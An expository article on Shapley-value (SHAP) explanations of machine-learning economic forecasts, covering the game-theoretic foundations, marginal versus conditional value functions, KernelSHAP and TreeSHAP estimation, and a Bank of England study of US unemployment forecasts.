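# Shapley-value explanations of machine-learning forecasts in economics and finance, and their statistical limits

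## What is a Shapley value, and why do economic forecasters use it?

Shapley-value explanations divide a machine-learning model's forecast into parts, one for each predictor. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might share it. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to the group's payoff by joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. In forecasting, the predictors are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the model's forecast and the forecast it would give without any information about current conditions.

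Researchers at central banks and universities have used the method to explain forecasts of inflation, unemployment, financial crises and asset returns. A predictor's attribution is the part of a forecast that the method credits to it. Shapley derived his rule from requirements that a division should meet, without reference to data or sampling error. An attribution therefore comes without a margin of error, and much of the statistical work on the subject concerns whether, and when, a forecaster can attach one.

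### A forecast without coefficients

Suppose that in month $t$ a forecaster has a list of predictors $x_t$, such as the oil price, a short-term interest rate and the growth of industrial production, and wants to predict an outcome $h$ months later, $y_{t+h}$. She fits a function $f$ to past pairs of predictors and later outcomes, then applies it to today's predictors. In *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, the Bank of England economists Buckmann and Joseph (2022) use this setup to forecast the yearly change in US unemployment twelve months ahead, from the latest change in unemployment and nine other monthly series that they chose by hand.

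If $f$ is a linear regression, the forecast is easy to explain because each predictor has a coefficient, which gives the change in the forecast for a one-unit change in that predictor, whatever values the others take. Forecasters use more flexible models because economic relations may be nonlinear, and the effect of one predictor may depend on the value of another. For example, a rise in interest rates may matter more when households carry a lot of debt. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the remaining errors. A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple nonlinear functions. With enough data, all three can approximate almost any relation, but none of them has a single coefficient for a predictor such as the oil price. A neural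 network has numerical weights, often thousands, but the oil price affects the forecast through many of them at once.

Buckmann and Joseph give several reasons why a central bank should not ignore how a model arrived at its forecast. Decision-makers and the public affected by their decisions want to know what those decisions are based on. Policy institutions also run several models side by side, and staff need to understand each one to reconcile the results. And a model may have fitted a coincidence in the historical data, which is hard to notice from the forecast alone. In a 2019 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, Joseph added that policymakers have to think about how relationships between variables might change once they act. This is much more demanding, because it concerns cause and effect in the economy as well as the workings of a model.

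### Dividing one forecast

A hypothetical model forecasts inflation from energy prices and labour-market tightness. It forecasts 2.0 per cent with no information about either, 3.0 with energy prices alone, 2.4 with labour-market tightness alone, and 4.2 with both. The task is to divide the rise of 2.2 percentage points, from 2.0 to 4.2, between the two inputs.

What each predictor adds depends on when it comes in:

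| Order of arrival | Energy prices add | Labour-market tightness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices, then labour market | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2 |
| Labour market, then energy prices | 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8 | 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 |
| Average over both orders | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Energy prices get 1.4 points and the labour market 0.8, which together make 2.2. The initial 2.0, the base value, belongs to neither.

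Simpler rules do not divide the 2.2-point gap correctly. Removing one predictor at a time from the full forecast gives 1.8 points for energy and 1.2 for the labour market. These add up to 3.0 because this rule counts the interaction between the two predictors twice. Adding one predictor at a time to the base value gives 1.0 and 0.4, which leaves out the interaction. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.8 points (2.2 less 1.0 less 0.4), and the Shapley value splits it evenly, giving each predictor 0.4 in addition to what it contributes alone.

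For any number of players, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ the payoff that a subset of them, a coalition $S$, can obtain, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is player $i$'s marginal contribution to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With two players, each bracket has a weight of one half, as in the table. For a forecast, $v(S)$ is the forecast given only the predictors in $S$, minus the base value. In the example, $v$ is 1.0 for energy prices, 0.4 for the labour market and 2.2 for both together.

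Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the same definition in terms of probability. If the players line up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and $P_i$ is the set of players ahead of $i$, then $\phi_i$ is the expected value of $v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)$.

One of the games in that paper is a market for gloves, in which one trader has a left glove, two traders have a right glove each, and a complete pair is worth a dollar. A rule that measures what is lost when each trader alone is removed would give the owners of the right gloves nothing, because either right glove can replace the other. A competitive market would also give them nothing, because the price of the good in oversupply falls to zero. The Shapley value gives each of them a sixth of a dollar and the owner of the left glove two thirds, because a given right glove completes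 the pair in one of the six orders in which the traders can arrive. Economic predictors are often near-substitutes too. Two measures of slack in the labour market may each look useless when the other is present, but the Shapley value still gives them both some credit.

### Why this rule and no other

Shapley's 1953 theorem established that only one rule meets a short list of requirements. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four:

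- Efficiency: the values of all the players sum to $v(N)$. In the inflation example, 1.4 and 0.8 sum to 2.2.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if the payoff is the sum of the payoffs of two games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.

Because Shapley values are linear, a forecaster who averages two models' forecasts can also average their attributions to explain the combined forecast, provided she fills in missing predictors the same way for both.

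Shapley's original statement covered only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging, as Dubey recalls in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975). Forecasts can easily break that condition, since two predictors that carry much the same information may add less together than the sum of what each adds alone. But the four requirements also single out the Shapley value when the rule has to cover every game, which is how Rozemberczki and colleagues state the theorem, so the original restriction is not a problem for forecasts.

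In 1985, H. Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. Monotonicity replaces the other two original requirements. It means that if a game changes so that a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's value must not fall. Neither set of requirements involves forecast errors or estimation, so whether the Shapley value is optimal for any statistical purpose is a separate question.

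### From games to SHAP

In an early statistical use, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), cited by Buckmann and Joseph, applied Shapley values to whole linear regressions with strongly correlated predictors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) extended their use to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Their models were classifiers, which give each possible label a score or a probability. They defined the payoff of a set of predictors as the expected prediction when only those predictors' values are known, minus the expected prediction when none are known.

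A simple logical example shows why the method is needed. The expression "1 or 1" is true, and it stays true if either value is hidden. Methods that hide one value at a time therefore give neither value any credit, which is wrong. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version, someone who can see neither value should give the expression a 3/4 probability of being true, since three of the four possible combinations make it true. Seeing either value raises the probability to 1. The method splits the difference of 1/4 equally, so each value gets 1/8.

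Shapley values were hard to compute because a model with $n$ predictors has $2^n$ coalitions, or 1,024 for the ten predictors in the unemployment model and more than a million for twenty. In earlier work, the same two authors had also retrained the classifier for each coalition. Their 2010 method does not retrain the model. It draws random orders of the predictors and random replacement values for those outside the coalition, then averages the marginal contributions.

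Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the approach SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is how most forecasters know it. They observed that six existing methods all express a prediction as a constant plus one term for each predictor. Drawing on Young's proof, they concluded that only the Shapley value gives terms that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy requires the constant and the terms to sum to the prediction. Missingness requires an absent predictor to get zero. Consistency is essentially Young's monotonicity, applied to a change of model.

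The theorem also requires symmetry to rule out a favoured order of predictors, although Lundberg and Lee treat symmetry as redundant. A rule that always adds energy prices first and credits each predictor with what it adds would satisfy the other three properties, but it would give 1.0 and 1.2 in the inflation example instead of 1.4 and 0.8.

The 2017 paper also recast the calculation as a weighted linear regression, which requires fewer evaluations of the model. Its authors released a Python library, shap, which *midr* (2025), a paper on a rival interpretation method, describes as the most widely recognised implementation.

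Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a predictive model becomes a game only when someone defines the payoff of each coalition. A neural network fitted to ten predictors cannot run on three, so the user has to choose a value function, a rule for what the model would predict when only some predictors are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the uniqueness theorem takes this rule as given, and different rules can produce different attributions from the same model.

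### The linear case

For a linear model the Shapley value reduces to something familiar. Let $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and fill in each unknown predictor from its overall distribution, ignoring any link to the known ones. Because the model is linear, this amounts to replacing each unknown $x_j$ with its mean $E[x_j]$. When predictor $i$ becomes known, the term $w_iE[x_i]$ turns into $w_ix_i$, and nothing else in the forecast moves. The change is the same whichever predictors were known before, so averaging over orders makes no difference:

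$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i]).$$

The attribution is the coefficient times the predictor's distance from its mean. If the coefficient on energy-price growth is 0.2, and energy prices have risen by 8 per cent against an average of 3, the attribution is 1.0. The attribution is zero in a month of average energy-price growth, however large the coefficient. The base value is the mean prediction, $b+\sum_j w_jE[x_j]$. Lundberg and Lee give it as $b$ alone, which is right only when every predictor has a mean of zero.

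A more obvious attribution would be the coefficient times the predictor's value, $w_ix_i$. Chen and colleagues observe that this implicitly compares the value with zero. Zero is an odd baseline for an unemployment rate, since no economy has a rate of zero and the attribution would be large in every month, good or bad.

### One forecast and the whole model

Each attribution applies to a single forecast, so energy prices may account for 1.4 points of this month's inflation forecast and almost none of the forecast a year later, even if the model is unchanged. A global importance score gives each predictor one number for the whole model over a set of observations. Forecasters can compute such a score from the attributions, but they cannot recover the attributions from the score.

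A variable's importance across many forecasts is usually measured by averaging the absolute values of its attributions. If energy prices contribute +1.4 points in one month and −1.4 in another, the plain average is zero, while the average absolute attribution is 1.4. Buckmann and Joseph divide each absolute attribution by the sum of all absolute attributions for the same observation, then average over observations to get the Shapley share. In the inflation example, which covers a single forecast, energy prices have a share of 64 per cent and the labour market 36 per cent.

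A single global score for a predictor doesn't show how its attribution varies with its value. For a neural network that predicts changes in UK unemployment, Joseph plotted the attribution of past growth in private debt against debt growth itself. The attribution rises with debt growth up to the average rate of debt growth, then falls. A large score also doesn't show that a predictor improves the forecast, because the score measures how far the predictor moves the model's output, and that movement can be in the wrong direction.

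### Terms from statistics

Economists judge forecasting models out of sample, on observations not used to fit them, because a flexible model can match its training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Buckmann and Joseph tested their models on 359 months, from January 1990 to November 2019. They refitted the machine-learning models every twelve months on all the data up to that point, and left a gap between the last training month and the first test month to keep later information out of the training data. They call the exercise "pseudo" out-of-sample because it uses revised figures, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

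Statistical inference uses a sample to learn about the data-generating process, the true but unknown mechanism that produces the observations. An estimand is the population quantity that an estimate is meant to approach, such as the true mean of a series. An attribution has more than one possible estimand. A researcher may want the exact Shapley value of the model as fitted, faults included, or the Shapley value that the best possible forecasting function would have under the data-generating process.

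An estimator is consistent if, as the sample grows, the probability that it falls within any given distance of the estimand approaches one. The literature also uses the word for an unrelated property, the one Lundberg and Lee call consistency. Rozemberczki and colleagues use the statistical sense when they report that the regression-based approximation of SHAP is consistent, but the sample there consists of coalitions drawn by a computer. Drawing more coalitions brings the approximation closer to the fitted model's own Shapley value but adds no information about the economy.

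To judge how far off an estimate may be, a researcher needs more than consistency, and she usually relies on asymptotic normality. This means that as the sample size $n$ grows, the distribution of the estimate's error, multiplied by a suitable factor (often $\sqrt n$), approaches a normal distribution. If that normal distribution centres on zero and she can estimate its spread, she can build a confidence interval, a range that would contain the estimand in a stated share of repeated samples. The usual 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so an attribution of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.3 has an interval from about 0.8 to 2.0. The interval is reliable only if the standard error reflects every source of error that matters and the sample is long enough for the normal approximation to hold.

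## How is a predictor left out of a forecast, and how much does the choice matter?

The inflation example above used a forecast of 3.0 per cent "with energy prices alone". A fitted model needs a number for every predictor, so leaving one out means replacing its value with something else. The value function determines the replacement, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice of this function as often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley analysis.

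A forecaster could avoid the problem by refitting the model on every subset of the predictors. But Chen and colleagues point out that the result would not really explain the model that made the forecast. Most methods therefore keep the original model and fill in values for the predictors left out.

### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ be the observed values of the known predictors, and $\bar S$ the set of predictors outside the coalition. The simplest rule takes every missing value from one reference observation, the baseline $x'$:

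$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

The baseline could be a quiet month or the sample mean of each predictor. The attributions are easy to compute, but they depend heavily on the baseline, and there is often no obvious choice. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary a baseline of zero can be, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as predictors. When male is coded as 0, being male gets an attribution of zero. Coding male as 1 instead changes the attribution to −10, although the model and the person are the same. A recession indicator in an economic model would have the same problem.

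The marginal value function averages over many reference observations:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\approx\frac1m\sum_{b=1}^{m}f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(b)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

The $m$ observations $x^{(b)}$ are the background data. For each background month, the method keeps the known values from the month under study, takes the missing values from the background month, and runs the model on the combined values. This preserves the dependence among the missing predictors but breaks the dependence between them and the known ones. The resulting attribution equals the average of the single-baseline attributions over the background months.

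The conditional value function keeps those links:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

If unemployment is known to be high and industrial production is missing, the conditional version averages only over the values of industrial production that occur with high unemployment. The marginal and conditional versions give the same result when the known and missing predictors are independent. Economic predictors are rarely independent, because most move with the business cycle.

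### What the background data do

The method measures a forecast against a norm set by the background data. For a linear model, the norm is each predictor's mean in those data. The earlier attribution of 1.0 for energy-price growth of 8 per cent assumed a background average of 3 per cent. With background data from an energy crisis, when growth averaged 12 per cent, the same model would give an attribution of −0.8. Both figures are correct, but they compare the 8 per cent with different norms. A forecaster who refits her model every year and uses the latest training sample as background also changes the norm every year, so her attributions can drift even when the model barely changes.

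For nonlinear models, attributions can depend on more than the mean of the background. If a forecast is the square of a single predictor, the marginal attribution is $x^2-E[X^2]$. Since $E[X^2]$ is the squared mean plus the variance, a more volatile background lowers the attribution even if its mean is the same. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report this dependence on the variance and show that attributions also depend on which model output the analyst explains. A model of financial crises may produce log-odds, a probability, or a yes-or-no warning. The attributions for these outputs can differ in which predictor matters most, and even in the sign of its effect. The output can also be a whole distribution instead of a point forecast. Schröder (2024), in *Mixing it up*, divides shifts in the forecast distribution of US inflation, including shifts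 in the probability of high inflation, among its predictors.

### Why the uniqueness theorem does not settle the choice

Shapley's uniqueness theorem assumes that every coalition of predictors already has a payoff, so it does not determine which value function to use. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by stating the theorem for a given "simplification function", a fixed rule that turns each list of present and absent predictors into an input for the model.

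In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that because the game can be built in many ways, the uniqueness claim is no reason to prefer any one of them. The requirements apply to the payoffs $v$, but users tend to read them as guarantees about the model $f$. For example, the null-player requirement gives zero credit to a predictor that never changes $v$, but a predictor that never changes $f$ may still change $v$ if it helps to guess the values of other predictors.

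They then prove that, under some technical conditions, the single-baseline version is the only method that satisfies five requirements on the model $f$ itself. Three of these are linearity, symmetry, and zero credit for predictors that the model does not use. The fourth is that changing a predictor's units must not change its attribution, so temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The fifth is that if the model's output never falls when a predictor rises, a higher value of that predictor must not lower its attribution. This is a stronger theorem for explaining models, but it still takes the baseline as given.

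### Credit for a predictor the model never uses

In this example, a model has two predictors but ignores the second, so $f(x)=x_1$. Both predictors are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the month under study. They could be standardised employment growth and industrial production growth in a good month. The forecast is 1 and the average forecast is 0, so the two predictors' Shapley values must sum to 1.

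| Known predictors | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal version fills in $x_1$ from its overall distribution, which has a mean of 0. The conditional version uses the fact that $x_2$ is high. For normal variables,

$$E[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]=\mu_1+\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}(x_2-\mu_2),$$

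where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means, $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance and $\sigma_2^2$ is the variance of $X_2$. With the numbers above, this is 0.8.

Each predictor's attribution is the average of what it adds over the two possible orders. In the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In the conditional version, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, so it gets 0.6. The unused predictor, $x_2$, adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.4.

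If $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, the forecast is exactly average, yet the conditional attributions are −0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. Knowing only the high value of $x_2$ raises the expected forecast, and adding the value of $x_1$ brings it back to the average.

The same thing happens in real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) applies both versions to a model that predicts mortality from a US health survey. According to Chen and colleagues, body mass index got high conditional attributions even when the model did not use it, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

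### True to the model, or true to the data?

The dispute goes back to the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined the payoff as a conditional expectation, then proposed to approximate it with a marginal expectation by assuming that the predictors are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal expectation is the correct payoff. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional expectation and try to estimate it without assuming independence.

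Janzing and colleagues treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish the real quantity, such as actual unemployment, from the number that someone types into the program. An analyst can set some of the inputs by hand and leave the others to vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a variable by intervention, the expected output is

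$$E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal payoff. This is why the literature also calls it interventional. The argument needs no assumptions about causes in the economy, and it supports no conclusions about them either.

Conditional attributions can also mislead about the direction of an effect. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function $100x+y$ when the $(x, y)$ pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The attribution of $y$ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) but about −7.9 at (1, 1), even though raising $y$ increases the function. The attribution falls because a high $y$ makes a high $x$ less likely, and $x$ has a hundred times the weight. An economist who read the attributions as the model's response to $y$ would get the sign wrong.

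The argument for the conditional version is that the marginal version runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Suppose the month under study falls in a deep recession, with unemployment up by four percentage points over the year and industrial production down by 12 per cent. To find the payoff of unemployment alone, the marginal version draws industrial production from the background months, most of which come from ordinary times or booms. The model then has to forecast for an economy in which unemployment has risen by four points while industrial production has grown by 5 per cent, aLike combination for which it has no training data. A decision tree returns the average outcome of some group of quite different months, and a neural network extrapolates its fitted curves beyond the data. These outputs have the same weight in the attributions as forecasts from realistic inputs.

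Some of the artificial combinations that the marginal method produces are impossible as well as unlikely. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with predictors $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3=x_1x_2$. Drawing $x_3$ separately almost always breaks this identity. Economic models contain many such identities, for example when they include an interest-rate spread and the two rates it comes from. They also cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial combinations, so that the attributions look fair.

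A related weakness appears when predictors are close substitutes. If the correlation in the example above were 1 instead of 0.8, the models $f(x)=x_1$ and $f(x)=x_2$ would make identical forecasts every month. Marginal attributions would give all the credit to $x_1$ for the first model and to $x_2$ for the second, so they would mostly depend on which of two equivalent series the fitting algorithm picked. Conditional attributions would be 0.5 for each predictor in both models.

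The conditional version also has a problem with duplicates, because its results depend on which variables the analyst counts as players. In the inflation example, energy prices got 1.4 points and labour-market tightness got 0.8. Suppose the analyst adds an exact copy of the labour-market series. Under the formulas that Kumar and colleagues give for this case, energy prices get 1.53 points and each labour-market series gets 0.33. The labour market's total falls from 0.8 to 0.67, although the forecast and the available information have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

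### How large are the differences?

Aas and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where they could calculate the exact conditional values. With three normally distributed predictors, the marginal method was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation passed 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed and heavy-tailed predictors, the marginal method's mean absolute error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method.

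These numbers show how far apart the two versions can be, but we can't use them to judge which is right, because the benchmark was the conditional value itself. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues have the opposite problem. They fitted linear models and found that the marginal method came closer to the truth, but they defined the truth as the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

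Aas and colleagues fitted a boosted-tree model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 measures of customers' bank balances and transactions, many of them strongly correlated, and sorted the measures into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group contributed most to raising the predicted default risk under the conditional method and most to lowering it under the marginal method. The two methods agreed closely for measures that were nearly independent of the others.

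The conditional version is much harder to estimate, however, because it requires the distribution of the missing predictors for every coalition. Averaging over past months with the same known values fails because continuous data, such as monthly growth rates to several decimal places, almost never repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the data is unique, the only matching observation is the one under study. The first predictor in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every predictor the same attribution, whatever the model.

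All the remedies require further assumptions. Aas and colleagues assume that the predictors are jointly normal, or let each predictor have any distribution but assume a normal pattern of dependence between them, or give more weight to past observations that resemble the current one. In the last method, a smoothing parameter sets how fast the weights fall with distance. As it grows, the weights become equal and the result approaches the marginal version. Chen and colleagues prefer to train a second model to imitate the first when some inputs are missing, but a few hundred months of macroeconomic data is little to train it on.

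Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats the marginal and conditional versions as different estimands, with neither uniformly preferable. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* also makes the choice depend on the application. A central bank can therefore choose according to what its staff want to know. If they want to know which series moved the model's forecast this month, perhaps because they suspect an error in the data, the marginal version is suitable, and it correctly gives zero attribution to a series the model doesn't use. If they want to know which parts of the month's news pointed towards higher inflation, the conditional version is closer to their question, but a large attribution then doesn't show that the model relied on that predictor.

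### Exact calculation and random orders

Once the value function and background data are fixed, the exact Shapley value can be computed from the payoffs of all $2^p$ coalitions of $p$ predictors. In the marginal version, each payoff requires one model run per background month. Explaining one forecast with ten predictors and 300 background months takes about 307,000 runs, which is feasible for a fast model. With thirty predictors, this calculation is infeasible because there are more than a billion coalitions.

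Permutation sampling, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko used in 2010, averages over a random selection of predictor orders rather than all of them. In a common variant, one pass through an order gives a contribution for every predictor, and these contributions always sum to the forecast minus the base value.

The standard error of this average shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the inflation example, energy prices add either 1.0 or 1.8 points with equal probability, so the standard deviation of one draw is 0.4. The standard error is therefore 0.04 after 100 random orders and 0.02 after 400.

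Following each sampled order with its reverse often improves the estimate far more than drawing extra orders. When two predictors interact, the interaction is credited to whichever comes second. In the reverse order it is credited to the other, so the average splits it evenly, as the Shapley value does. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if the payoff contains no interactions among three or more predictors.

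### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the regression method from the 2017 SHAP paper, draws coalitions instead of orders. It rests on the fact that the Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive formula that best fits the payoffs, under a particular set of weights. With $v(\varnothing)=0$, they minimise

$$\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\subsetneq N}\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

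subject to $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)$. The fraction gives most weight to very small and very large coalitions, which show most clearly what a predictor does alone and what it adds to all the others. With ten predictors, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights and runs an ordinary regression on the sample. The standard software uses the marginal value function, although the regression itself works with any of the three.

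Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examined the simulation error of this method. They derived an exactly unbiased version whose variance is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled coalitions. When they explained a prediction from census data 250 times, the original version had almost no bias and a much lower variance than the new one, so they recommend the original. They also proposed paired sampling, which adds each sampled coalition's complement, the set of all the predictors it leaves out. In their tests, this cut the variance considerably for both versions.

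They could not derive the error distribution of the original version, but Mayer and Wüthrich later did. For a fixed value function,

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\phi_n-\phi)\;\to\;N(0,\mathcal T),$$

where $\hat\phi_n$ is the estimate from $n$ coalitions and $\mathcal T$ is a covariance matrix that the user can estimate from the same draws. In an example with four players and 1,000 repetitions, the formula matched the actual spread of the estimates with only 256 coalitions. They also proved that pairing never increases the asymptotic variance. Paired KernelSHAP, like paired permutation sampling, is exact when interactions involve at most two predictors, provided the sample contains enough different coalitions.

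Neither sampling method is always better. In a ten-player example, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders gave a smaller error than a pair of coalitions but required 20 payoffs instead of two. For the same number of payoffs, KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions, was more precise. In Chen and colleagues' tests on boosted-tree models, paired KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 predictors. With 280 predictors, methods that sample more for the predictors whose contributions vary most did better, probably because many predictors contributed almost nothing.

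These standard errors cover only the error from sampling orders or coalitions. They leave out the uncertainty from fitting the model on limited data, and also the error from using only a sample of the background data, which is easy to overlook. For example, an analyst may save time by replacing 300 background months with a random 50. Sampling more coalitions will then bring the estimate closer to the Shapley value for those 50 months, which may differ from the value for all 300.

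### TreeSHAP

For random forests and boosted trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of the trees. It has two variants, which use different value functions.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes the marginal version. It calculates the contribution of each leaf, or final branch, of a tree for each background observation, then adds these contributions across leaves and trees. Chen and colleagues describe the result as exact for the given background data. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background observations.

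Path-dependent TreeSHAP is meant to estimate the conditional version and needs no separate background data. When a tree splits on a missing predictor, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training observations that went each way. Suppose a tree splits first on unemployment and then, among the months of high unemployment, on industrial production. If only unemployment is known, and it is high, the algorithm weights the two industrial production branches by their frequency in months of high unemployment, as the conditional version requires. If only industrial production is known, the algorithm weights the unemployment branches by their overall frequency, without adjusting for the known level of industrial production.

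The variant therefore accounts for only some of the dependence between predictors. Its result is the same on every run, but it is a biased estimate of the conditional value. In the heavy-tailed simulation by Aas and colleagues, its error was 1.18, the same as marginal KernelSHAP's. It also assigns zero to any variable that appears in none of the trees. For a tree that approximates $f(x)=x_1$, it would assign zero to $x_2$, whose true conditional value is 0.4.

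Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. So two studies that both report "SHAP values" for a random forest may have estimated different quantities, depending on their software version and settings. To make its results comparable, a study has to name the value function and the background data as well as the algorithm.

### Groups of predictors

Macroeconomic datasets often contain a hundred or more series, many of them closely related, and a model may also use several lags of each. Individual attributions then become small, numerous and hard to tell apart. Aas and colleagues suggest clustering the predictors by correlation and summing the attributions within each cluster. A group of related series may matter a lot together even if none of them ranks in the top ten alone.

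The alternative, used in *groupShapley* (2021), is to treat each group as a single player whose members all join a coalition together. This also reduces the computation, since eight groups have only 256 coalitions, however many series they contain. A group's attribution can differ from the sum of its members' individual attributions. In the inflation example with the duplicated labour-market series, the individual attributions add up to 0.67 points for the labour market, while a single labour-market player gets 0.8. An advantage of group players is that adding another copy of a series does not change the result.

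Grouping predictors also narrows the gap between the marginal and conditional versions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group in the example with a correlation of 0.8, that group gets the whole unit under both versions. Values within a group always come from the same month, so they are consistent with each other. Values from different groups can still be inconsistent under the marginal version, because a recession moves output, employment, credit and asset prices at once, and this version will still combine labour-market data from a recession with factory output from a boom.

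## What have Shapley values revealed about macroeconomic and financial forecasts?

Forecasters use attributions to explain a single forecast, to see the shape of the relationships a model has learned, to compare models, and to tell policymakers what a forecast is based on. The Bank of England economists Buckmann and Joseph demonstrated all four uses in their 2022 study of US unemployment, and later studies of inflation in India and Indonesia use its methods.

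### Forecasting US unemployment a year ahead

The data come from FRED-MD, a public database of monthly US series, and run from 1959 to 2019. Besides the latest change in unemployment, the predictors are the three-month Treasury bill rate, real personal income, industrial production, consumption, the S&P 500 share index, business loans, consumer prices, the oil price and the M2 money stock. Buckmann and Joseph picked each to represent a different economic channel. Most enter the models as three-month changes.

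They compared gradient boosting, a random forest, a neural network and support vector regression with several simpler models. Support vector regression fits a nonlinear curve and ignores errors below a set size. The simplest model, AR1, uses only past unemployment changes. Ridge regression is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting. To reduce the role of chance, they trained each full model on 30 random resamples of the training data, repeated this with ten random seeds, and averaged the forecasts.

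The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the forecast error in percentage points, for all 359 test months and for three parts of that period.

| Model | 1990–2019 | 1990s | 2000 to Aug 2008 | Sept 2008 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.718 |
| Support vector regression | 0.565 | 0.470 | 0.489 | 0.709 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.762 |
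| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.762 |
| AR1 | 0.608 | 0.472 | 0.503 | 0.811 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.481 | 0.886 |

Gradient boosting's error was 8 per cent lower than AR1's and about 13 per cent lower than ridge regression's. Most of the advantage came after September 2008. All three models predicted too small a rise in unemployment during the financial crisis and too large a rise during the recovery, but gradient boosting was the least biased and predicted the rise earlier.

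The machine-learning models' lead over AR1 is less certain than their lead over the linear regressions. The authors used the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether a difference in average forecast error could be due to chance, and got a p-value of 0.063 for gradient boosting against AR1. Their version of the test also treats the forecasts as one-month-ahead, but forecasts made twelve months ahead have overlapping errors. When the authors allowed for this overlap, they found no significant difference in root mean squared error between the random forest and the autoregression. The attributions therefore explain a model that probably forecasts somewhat better than AR1.

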